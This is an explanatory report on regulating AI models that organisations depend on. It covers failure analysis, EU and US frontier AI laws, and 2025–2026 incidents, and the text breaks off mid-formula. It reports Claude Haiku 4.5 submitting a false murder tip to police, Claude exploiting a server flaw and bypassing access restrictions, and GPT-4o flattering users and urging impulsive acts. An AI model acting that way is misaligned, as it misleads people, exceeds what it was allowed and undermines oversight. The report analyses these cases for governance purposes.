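# Governing AI systems that have become critical infrastructure

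## What makes an AI system critical infrastructure, and how running one differs from launching one

Critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy, public health or safety. Examples include power grids, water mains, payment networks and telephone exchanges. In the 2020s, banks, government offices, software firms and armed forces began to rely on large general-purpose AI models for part of their work. These are called foundation models because many other products are built on them. A few companies, known as frontier AI developers, train the most capable models and sell access to them over the internet. A hospital's scheduling tool, a bank's fraud screen and a programmer's assistant may have different brand names but send requests to the same model.

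Much of the argument about AI safety concerns whether a new model is too dangerous to release, and who gets to decide. Once many organisations rely on a model, its failure, corruption or sudden removal can also do serious harm, even if it passed every test before release. Regulators of electricity, telecoms and banking have dealt with similar problems for decades, though in systems that behave rather differently.

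### What the law counts as critical

The definition of critical infrastructure that American officials cite most often dates from shortly after the attacks of September 2001 and appears in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, section 5195c of title 42. It covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of them. Software can qualify because the definition includes virtual systems. The same section makes it national policy that disruptions be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect" and manageable. A foundation model fits that policy badly because a fault in the model itself can reach users in every region at once.

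The test depends on consequences, so a system can meet it before any official has put the system on a list. Lists also have a poor record. Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. US policy later put more emphasis on keeping functions running, with designs that make any single component less critical. This approach suits AI because few users need a particular model, but they do need fraud checks, drug reviews and software repairs to continue without it.

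How close an AI system comes to the statutory threshold depends on how many essential functions rely on it, how hard it is to replace, and how few firms supply it.

Current figures measure use better than reliance. Eurostat found that about 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian infrastructure operators in communications, energy and water between December 2025 and April 2026. At 26 of them, staff were using public AI tools that the organisation had not approved, and some interviewees estimated that 80 or 90% of staff did so. The researchers found no safety-critical use and no use of AI agents, which are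 programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

If every public chatbot had stopped working that April, Australian taps would presumably have kept running. But many of these operators would have struggled to work out which of their reports and procedures relied on one, and without knowing that, they could not plan for an outage.

The case for treating AI as critical infrastructure may be strongest on the security part of the statutory test. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, reports that US forces have used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in operations in Iran. It also lists civilian uses, including the Food and Drug Administration's review of drug applications. ARI wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, and a list of uses does not establish that losing any one of them would be debilitating.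 Establishing that requires knowing what would happen after the loss.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a study centred on British financial firms, sorts AI dependencies by what a firm could do if the component vanished. A dependency is substitutable if the firm can adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the firm can fall back on something simpler, such as a manual procedure or a fixed set of rules. It is irreducible if the firm can do neither, so that losing the component means losing the service. A dependency can change class without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a bank that puts a chatbot in front of a staffed call centre has a degradable dependency, but every cut to the call centre moves that dependency closer to irreducible.

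Firms can roughly measure substitutability. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that a financial firm name, for each model it uses, the next-best model from a different provider and record the gap in Elo points, a rating scale borrowed from chess. If only one provider's model is good enough for several important uses, the firm depends on that provider and cannot easily switch. The gap measures only quality. The paper also calls for separate operational, security, legal and risk reviews of any fallback, which a firm can hardly begin during an outage.

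A whole sector may be unable to replace an AI system even if any one firm could. A single bank might move to a rival model within a day, but if every bank in a country had to move on the same day, the rival would need spare computing capacity for all of them. The number of suppliers therefore matters separately from how easily one firm can switch. It already matters in British finance, where Shelby notes that around three quarters of firms were using AI by late 2024.

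*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a mathematical model of institutions whose agents all call one foundation model. The minimum level of system-wide risk rises as reliance concentrates on the shared foundation model, and no single institution can lower that minimum through its own precautions. Because the paper's parameters are illustrative, the result shows the direction of the effect but not its size. EconoTimes reports that researchers at the European Central Bank reached a compatible view using surveys and evidence from banks and funds. They found that institutions using AI for quite different tasks can still share a risk.

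### A tool inside the grid, or a model underneath many sectors

People use the phrase "AI in critical infrastructure" for two situations that call for different treatment. In the first, an electricity company may run an AI tool to forecast demand or spot a failing transformer. The tool is part of the company's own system, the electricity regulator already oversees the company, and a fault at least begins inside one firm. In the second, electricity companies, banks and ministries all use the same foundation model. None of them owns it, and no one sector's regulator sees all of its uses.

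In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) contrast a failed model at a bank, which may send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with a failed AI control system at a utility, which may cause a power outage. The contrast seems fair for one bank but is less convincing for a model that many banks share. If several hundred banks screened payments with the same model and it began to block legitimate ones, the result would look much more like the utility's failure. Pendleton and colleagues also observe that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, because AI needs electricity, water and telecoms. A long blackout could therefore disable the AI tools that engineers had planned to use to end it.

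### Two kinds of governance

Launch governance consists of the tests, reviews and permissions that determine whether a developer may release a system. Operating governance consists of the duties that apply while people depend on the system: keeping the service running, controlling changes, reporting incidents, repeating tests and ensuring an orderly exit.

Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks show what launch governance covers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) tabulates twelve of them. In a typical commitment, the developer promises to add security measures and controls on use if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. The listed risks include biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, automated AI research and loss of control. The strictest responses include withholding the model and halting development.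 Loss of service to customers is not among the listed risks. The frameworks are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from getting out, so this omission is not a defect, but it leaves the job of keeping the service running unaddressed.

Shelby frames the two jobs as two questions: "Is the system fit to be relied upon?" and "Does the service survive when it is not?" The questions do not match launch and operation perfectly, because some rules about trustworthy AI continue to apply after release. For instance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes serious incident reporting for the most advanced ones. Still, answering the two questions takes mostly different evidence.

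| | Launch governance | Operating governance |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model safe enough to release? | Do essential services carry on if the model fails, changes or disappears? |
| Object of study | The model | The service, with everything it relies on |
| Who must answer | The developer, and a regulator where the law provides for one | The provider, the organisations that depend on it, and an authority able to see across them |
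| Evidence | Capability tests, trial attacks by hired testers, a written safety case | Rehearsed fallbacks, recovery times, records of changes and incidents, checks on accuracy in use |
| Cautious response to doubt | Hold the model back | Repair it in service, or move users off it in good order |

A safe release cannot establish that an AI system will be safe to depend on, because no one depends on it yet. On release day, no hospital has rebuilt its admissions desk around the model. Reliance builds up afterwards through thousands of separate customer decisions, while the developer's test results stay the same. Shelby's central example is a system that is accurate, fair, well documented and properly overseen, but is also a firm's only means of delivering an important service, with no rehearsed way to continue if the provider fails.

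The system can also get worse after it has passed. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model at a firm that gradually enters a new customer segment. The model answers every application on time and the availability monitors show no problem, but its decisions fit the new customers less and less well. Engineers call this silent degradation. Under a rule that counts hours of outage, it would not count as a failure. To catch it, the firm has to check the model's answers and decide in advance how much inaccuracy it will accept. Shelby concedes that this is considerably harder for a model reached through an outside provider's interface, where the provider may change the version without notice.

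The last row of the table is probably the biggest practical difference. Before release, a regulator in doubt can say no, and the result is mostly delay and forgone benefit. Once hospitals and banks rely on the model, switching it off disrupts them, possibly more than the fault that prompted the shutdown. A regulator whose only power is to stop a model may then find that doing so would cause too much harm.

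Customers share responsibility with the developer for preparing for failures. If a bank replaces its call centre with an AI system, only the bank can keep enough staff employed and in practice to take over. But the bank cannot see how many other firms depend on the same provider, and it may not know what the rival product it bought as a backup is built on. A failure can therefore do far more damage than the bank expects.

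### Why a second supplier may help so little

The usual protection against a service failing is to keep a backup ready. How well this works depends on common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate systems at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline for modelling these failures to a 1975 American reactor safety study, and stress that they can undo the benefit of redundancy. The standard tool is the beta-factor model, whose dominance Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat attribute to IEC 61508, an international safety standard that takes the model into account.

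The model divides each component's failures into those it suffers alone and those that come from a cause it shares with the others. Let *q* be the fraction of time that a service is down, and let β (beta) be the share of that downtime with a common cause. For two identical services, the fraction of time when both are down is approximately:

βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The left-hand term represents the shared cause, which makes both services fail together. The squared term is the chance that two unrelated failures overlap.

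A service that is down 0.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If it has a fully independent backup of the same quality, so that β is zero, both are down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes. If 20% of each one's downtime instead has a shared cause, such as a cloud company on which both run, the shared term alone is 0.2 × 0.005, or 0.1% of the year. Both are then down at the same time for about 9 hours, some forty times longer than if their failures were independent.

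Even a β of 2% would leave both down for a little over an hour. Adding a third provider on the same cloud, with the same 20% shared cause, would cut the 9 hours of downtime by only about eight minutes, because almost all of it comes from the cloud. Moving the backup to a different cloud would reduce the downtime far more.

The 20% is an illustration, and the right figure for any pair of AI services would have to come from their outage records. The effect is routine in engineering. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a software maker's tutorial, calculates a yearly failure probability for an example pair of redundant computer disks, which is 0.0016 with the common cause counted and 0.0003 without it. The model is crude because, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states, it assumes that a common cause takes down every component in the group, whereas a real cloud fault might spare some customers.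 It also leaves out failures that spread from one service to another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a common weakness that hits several services from a disruption in one service that contributes to failure in another. For example, if one AI provider went down, its customers could overload another, even if the two providers had nothing in common.

AI adds a kind of joint failure in which no system stops working. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes a study by Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes concentration risk, which comes from common suppliers, from correlation risk, where separate systems keep running but make similar mistakes because they learned from similar data or follow similar logic. The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It identifies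 exposures but does not measure how often failures occur.

Existing measurements are partly reassuring. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a small independent study, compared models on 27,842 shared questions. Raw agreement was high, with a median of 0.498, but the median correlation fell to −0.018 after an adjustment for each question's difficulty, so the models failed together mostly because the questions were hard. In a further test of ten models, a small dependence of about 0.07 remained between models from different developers. Severely conflicting instructions, however, multiplied joint failures more than fourfold. An average measured in ordinary conditions may therefore be a poor guide to the failures an attacker could cause deliberately. Zinner also found almost no match between developers' names and the groups of models that failed together, so counting vendors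 is an unreliable way to count independent systems.

### Structural weaknesses

Two backups hosted on the same cloud are an example of a structural weakness, which is a flaw in how a system is arranged rather than a bug in one part. The weakness can exist even when every component works as its makers intended, so testing the components one at a time tends to miss it.

Reliance on a single supplier is the most obvious kind. Shelby describes a financial firm that uses one frontier-model provider for its customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. Each use may not be critical on its own, but one outage interrupts work all over the firm, and managers will notice this dependence only if somebody looks at all the uses together.

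A shared component is harder to see, because products that customers bought separately can all depend on it. In July 2025 an attacker planted malicious instructions in the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install in their working environment. The extension had 964,000 installations, according to ARI, and only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Shared components can also be physical, and ARI cites Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 as an example.

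As an example of a missing fallback, Shelby imagines a bank that replaces its rule-based payment monitoring with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old rules. The bank has made its dependency on the model irreducible, perhaps without anyone senior deciding to do so. A fallback that exists only on paper is not much better. Shelby calls a manual fallback "fictional" if it has no staff, or if the staff have forgotten how to do the work, and recommends that firms exercise their fallbacks to find out whether they work.

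Excessive access means that an AI system has more authority than its task requires. Suppose a company deploys an agent to match invoices against orders and also lets it send payments. A clerk would ordinarily review a wrong match before any money was sent, but this agent sends the payment first, and anyone who can feed it a forged invoice can make it do the same. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on frontier AI and infrastructure security, recommends that authority over high-risk or irreversible actions in critical infrastructure be limited, observable and reversible, with a human fallback. For the invoice agent, that could mean a cap on each payment, a log that a person reads, and a delay long enough to cancel a payment.

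## What frontier AI laws require before and after release

By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers. Each law also applies after release, mainly by requiring developers to report certain accidents. None requires a developer to keep its service running for the organisations that depend on it.

### The European Union's two routes to "systemic risk"

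The EU's AI Act places light duties on all developers of foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, and heavier ones on developers of models "with systemic risk". According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a model falls into the second group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model that it finds to have equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

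The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A developer can estimate this total before training from its chips and the planned length of the run. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and it may argue that its model is an exception.

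The Commission considers seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when deciding on a designation. Only one concerns computing power. Four others cover the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the kinds of input and output, and performance on tests, including how autonomously the model can act. The last two, which concern reach, are the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the EU's internal market. The Act presumes that impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

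Article 55 of the Act then imposes four duties. The developer must evaluate the model, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Evaluation, risk reduction and security start before release and continue afterwards, while incident reporting mostly applies once the model is in use.

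An incident is serious under the Act if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Read literally, the word "irreversible" excludes most of the failures that infrastructure regulators worry about, because outages nearly always end. If a model's failure stopped a country's card payments for three days, for example, the disruption would be serious but reversible, so the developer might not have to report it unless it also caused one of the other harms.

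A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for reporting incidents, and developers that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. Signatories promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Infrastructure disruptions have the shortest deadline, although few infrastructure failures will meet the definition. The code also specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attack and harmful manipulation. It omits loss of service, as do the companies' own safety frameworks.

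These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

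The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems explicitly cover AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Until then, the Act places heavier requirements on foundation models used across many sectors than on AI tools used within the power grid.

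CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes how the Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of systems that a developer builds on its own model. A developer's own chatbot would be an example. National authorities generally still oversee an assistant that a bank builds on another company's model, so the AI Office may know a model well but know little about which users critically depend on it.

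### Three American states and a voluntary federal scheme

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York first passed a rather different law, then amended it in March 2026 to match California's closely. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that some of its duties do not apply until 2028.

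All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and put the main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk, and a transparency report whenever it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. Once a model is in use, the developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

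These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives California's thresholds as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Under the statute, the harm must also come from a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A week-long outage could cost a country far more than $1 billion and still fall outside the definition, because a model that stops working has done none of these things.

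California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The second is death or injury from loss of control of a model. The third is death or injury from someone stealing or altering a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The fourth, which doesn't require anyone to be harmed, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

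A developer in California has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours and directs reports to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Illinois limit is 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and California has a similar rule.

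Illinois is also the first state to require yearly independent audits, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. This requirement comes closer than anything in the other state laws to repeated inspection of a developer in operation. But the audits still focus on catastrophic risk, so an auditor would have little reason to ask whether a hospital could cope without the model.

The state laws may not survive in their present form. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warns that the federal government may challenge some of them under Executive Order 14365 or override them through a national framework.

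The federal government has no comparable statute. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month the Commerce Department used its separate export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Lawfare's analysis describes the two actions together as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders know little about how it operates.

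| | Before or at release | After release | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce risks; secure the model | Keep evaluating, reducing risks and securing; report serious incidents | AI Office, with power to investigate, seek withdrawal and fine |
| California | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report | Review the framework yearly; report critical safety incidents; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general seeks fines |
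| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report | Report critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports; attorney general seeks fines |
| Illinois, from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report | Report critical safety incidents; undergo yearly outside audits; renew an ownership statement | Emergency management agency and attorney general receive reports; attorney general seeks fines |
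| June 2026 executive order | Give the government access to the model, voluntarily | No known duty | No agency can compel access under the order |

Most of the duties after release are to tell an official that something has gone wrong. The American requirement to publish a new transparency report for a modified model comes closest to change control. But the report can appear on the same day as the modification, leaving customers no time to test the new version on their own work first.

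### Capability or reliance

Hacker and colleagues object that the European test measures the wrong thing. The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the breakdown of a whole system rather than one part. A bank with sensible loans can still fail because the banks that owe it money have failed, and inspecting that bank alone would not reveal the danger. The AI Act, by contrast, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act may therefore miss a small model embedded deep in critical infrastructure and cover a very large one that hardly anyone uses.

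A model can also lose its status as newer ones overtake it, even though its users and risks stay the same. This is a problem for infrastructure because organisations often keep an older version that they have tested and built their procedures around, so they could lose legal protection as they come to depend on it more. The fixed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations limits the problem, since a model that crossed it in training stays above it. But crossing it only creates a presumption, which the developer can contest.

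Supporters of the existing test reasonably reply that capability can be measured early, and that a regulator that waited for reliance to build up would start work after thousands of firms had already committed themselves. Some of the worst dangers also do not depend on how many people use a model. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is dangerous even if it has only one user.

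Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, offers another defence of thresholds based on size. She proposes a national register on which developers would confidentially disclose how they trained and tested their most advanced models. She would set the threshold at the point beyond which the government lacks knowledge of the models, without claiming that danger begins there. That seems a more honest account of what a threshold like 10²⁵ can do.

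Annex XIII already counts reach, through its threshold of 10,000 business users, and the Commission's power to designate a model for its "impact" appears to leave room for a case based on wide use. On the stricter reading of Hacker and colleagues, the Act's definition of systemic risk still requires a risk specific to advanced capabilities, so a model with ordinary capabilities could not qualify, however widely it was used. The EU does use a simple test of reach in its Digital Services Act, which places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, regardless of how sophisticated their software is.

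A model's reach is still only a rough measure of how much its customers rely on it. Ten thousand firms might use a model to edit emails and barely notice losing it, while five payment processors might be unable to settle accounts without it. To tell these situations apart, a regulator would need to know what each customer uses the model for and whether the customer has a working fallback, neither of which appears in Annex XIII.

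The reason for designating a model may matter less than the duties that follow. If the Commission designated a model solely because so many businesses used it, the developer would have to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents, but would have no explicit duty to give notice before retiring a version or to help customers switch to an alternative. Hacker and colleagues recommend that the Act separate its definition of systemic risk from its rules on which models must carry the heavier duties. That separation would also allow the Act to base pre-release duties on a model's capability and impose continuity duties once enough essential services depend on it.

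Hadfield's register shows why the two jobs need different tools. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, perhaps each time their software called it, so a government could quickly stop a dangerous model by suspending its registration. But suspending it would also simultaneously cut off every hospital and bank that relied on the model. With some redesign, the register could also record who the buyers are, so a regulator could see dependence building up before it had to make an urgent decision.

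### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that most of this regulation should apply to companies rather than models. It would cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount, and they expect five to ten American firms to meet that threshold.

Their main argument is that a measure of training computation quickly goes out of date. When legislators first adopted such measures, developers spent about 99% of a model's training computation on teaching it to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from later training and from reasoning for longer before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in a bill that California's governor vetoed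 that month. How to count training computation is also open to dispute. A developer might use one model to write training material for another, or restart a run that has crashed, and legislators would have to decide whether that computation counts. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the interpretation that kept it below.

A law that regulates the company avoids most of these disputes. It can also cover dangers that aren't tied to any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems. The three state laws partly take this approach, since their main duties depend on the developer's revenue as well as the size of its training runs.

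The case for placing duties on companies rather than on individual models is even stronger for operating governance, although Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about novel dangers at the frontier, not continuity. A service can fail because of a data centre, a login system or an unpaid bill even when the model works properly. Only a company can hold spare capacity, staff an incident desk or promise a year's notice before it retires a version. Customers also tend to stay with a company through many models, so a duty attached to each model would start over with every new one.

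Research spending is nevertheless as poor a guide to reliance as training computation. A cloud company that hosts other developers' models may train very little and still have thousands of hospitals as customers, while a well-funded laboratory with no product has none. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor, considers thresholds based on the developer, its costs, the model itself and the model's effects after release. To cover the cloud company but not the laboratory, a law would need to regulate companies and choose them by such effects, including how many essential services they support.

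### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched a description. Its task, which was internal to Anthropic, was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out sending forms.

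The tip went into the site's spam records and never reached a detective, and the police have not explained why. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay of about two months "unacceptable". Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, so its pre-release tests were long over.

Probably none of the laws would have required a report. In Europe, the AI Office would first have to show that a model as small as Haiku 4.5 carried systemic risk. Even then, the tip would probably not have been reportable, because it went to spam and caused no deaths, damage or disruption to the police website. California's law was also in force, but the tip matches none of its four kinds of incident. The statute covers deception of the developer, but the model's misleading tip went to the police. New York's and Illinois's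 laws had not yet taken effect, and they probably would not have required a report either, because they also focus on catastrophic risk. The June executive order reportedly concerns access before release.

If the incident had been serious enough to trigger the reporting rules, California's 15-day deadline and the longest deadline in the European code would both have run from 28 September to 13 October. New York and Illinois would have required a report by about 1 October. The stricter deadline would have saved at most six days out of 81, because every deadline runs from when the developer finds out. The ordinary reports would have gone to the AI Office or a state agency. None of these rules would have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police department, the only body that could have wasted an investigator's time on the tip.

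Legislators have reasons to set a high threshold for reporting. Trivial reports could overwhelm small state offices, and developers might stop looking for incidents if each discovery created legal work. Anthropic disclosed this incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), though no law clearly required it to. The report also describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal. It briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved.

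But harmless incidents can warn regulators of faults before anyone is hurt. The false tip revealed a gap in the instructions and a long delay in noticing the result, and both would also have been there if the form had gone to an ambulance dispatcher. Telecoms regulators, by comparison, collect reports of outages above a certain size whether or not anyone was harmed.

A faster warning would have required Anthropic to check its agents' actions soon after they took them. The European code partly addresses this by asking signatories to look for serious incidents and suggesting outside sources such as police and media reports. But in Philadelphia, the police had the tip in their records all summer without knowing that an AI had written it.

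## Changing a model that millions already use: faults at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

After releasing a model, developers retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions, move it to different chips and eventually switch it off. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in the year after its release. A customer who tested it in May 2024 was relying on a rather different model by spring 2025.

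Change control is the set of checks an operator makes before and after altering a system in use. Telephone companies need it for network upgrades, and software companies need it for almost everything they ship. A 2024 failure at a security company is a useful comparison for AI because its effects were immediate and easy to see.

### An update sent to every machine

CrowdStrike sells software that detects intruders on organisations' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a small file of detection rules to its customers' Windows machines, which began to crash. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected devices. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

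The underlying fault was almost five months old. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a release in February had introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, while the program supplied only 20 values to compare against them. Every test rule, and the first four rules sent to customers, accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July a new rule specified a value for the 21st field, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

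CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released the program itself in stages, first to staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules bypassed both the stages and the version choice. CrowdStrike treated them as data rather than code, and wanted to send them quickly because attackers often change their methods. A customer that had stayed a version behind could still crash.

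CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many machines crashed again before they could download the correction, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* directed their owners to a manual workaround. About 99% of the affected software was back online ten days after the crash.

### GPT-4o learns to flatter

OpenAI's fault in April 2025 came from how it trained a model update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

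Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. Besides complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

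The update passed its tests, but no release test measured flattery. It generally scored well on standard question sets, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test scores and A/B results and released the update. It later described that decision as wrong.

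The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it partly measured approval through the same buttons whose data OpenAI had just added to the training. If users' clicks favour flattery, training on them can make the model more flattering and also raise its score in the test.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering version ran at full scale for roughly four days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

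In that earlier, shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. It disclosed them in the fuller account of 2 May and announced changes to its release process. OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for flattery before release, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

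### Three faults without an outage

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models kept answering, but some of their answers got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic had not retrained the models.

The longest-running fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming option to read much longer documents. At first, this affected 0.8% of requests to that model. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The router also tended to send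 follow-up messages to the same server, so a user whose message was misrouted could get one bad answer after another.

A configuration error on 25 August corrupted some output from servers that used Google's TPU chips. Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in answers to English questions, as did obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

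The last fault was in how Claude chose words. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely words, but under certain conditions it returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this defect. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not report what share of requests this fault affected, or what share had corrupted output.

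Anthropic had tested its changes on standard question sets and on small groups of users, called canary groups. Some simple arithmetic shows how a test can miss a fault like the routing error. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right, but only 40% when a request reaches the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go astray, the average score falls by 0.32 percentage points. When a tester compares two versions on *n* questions each, the standard error of the difference (its typical random variation) is about:

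√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n)

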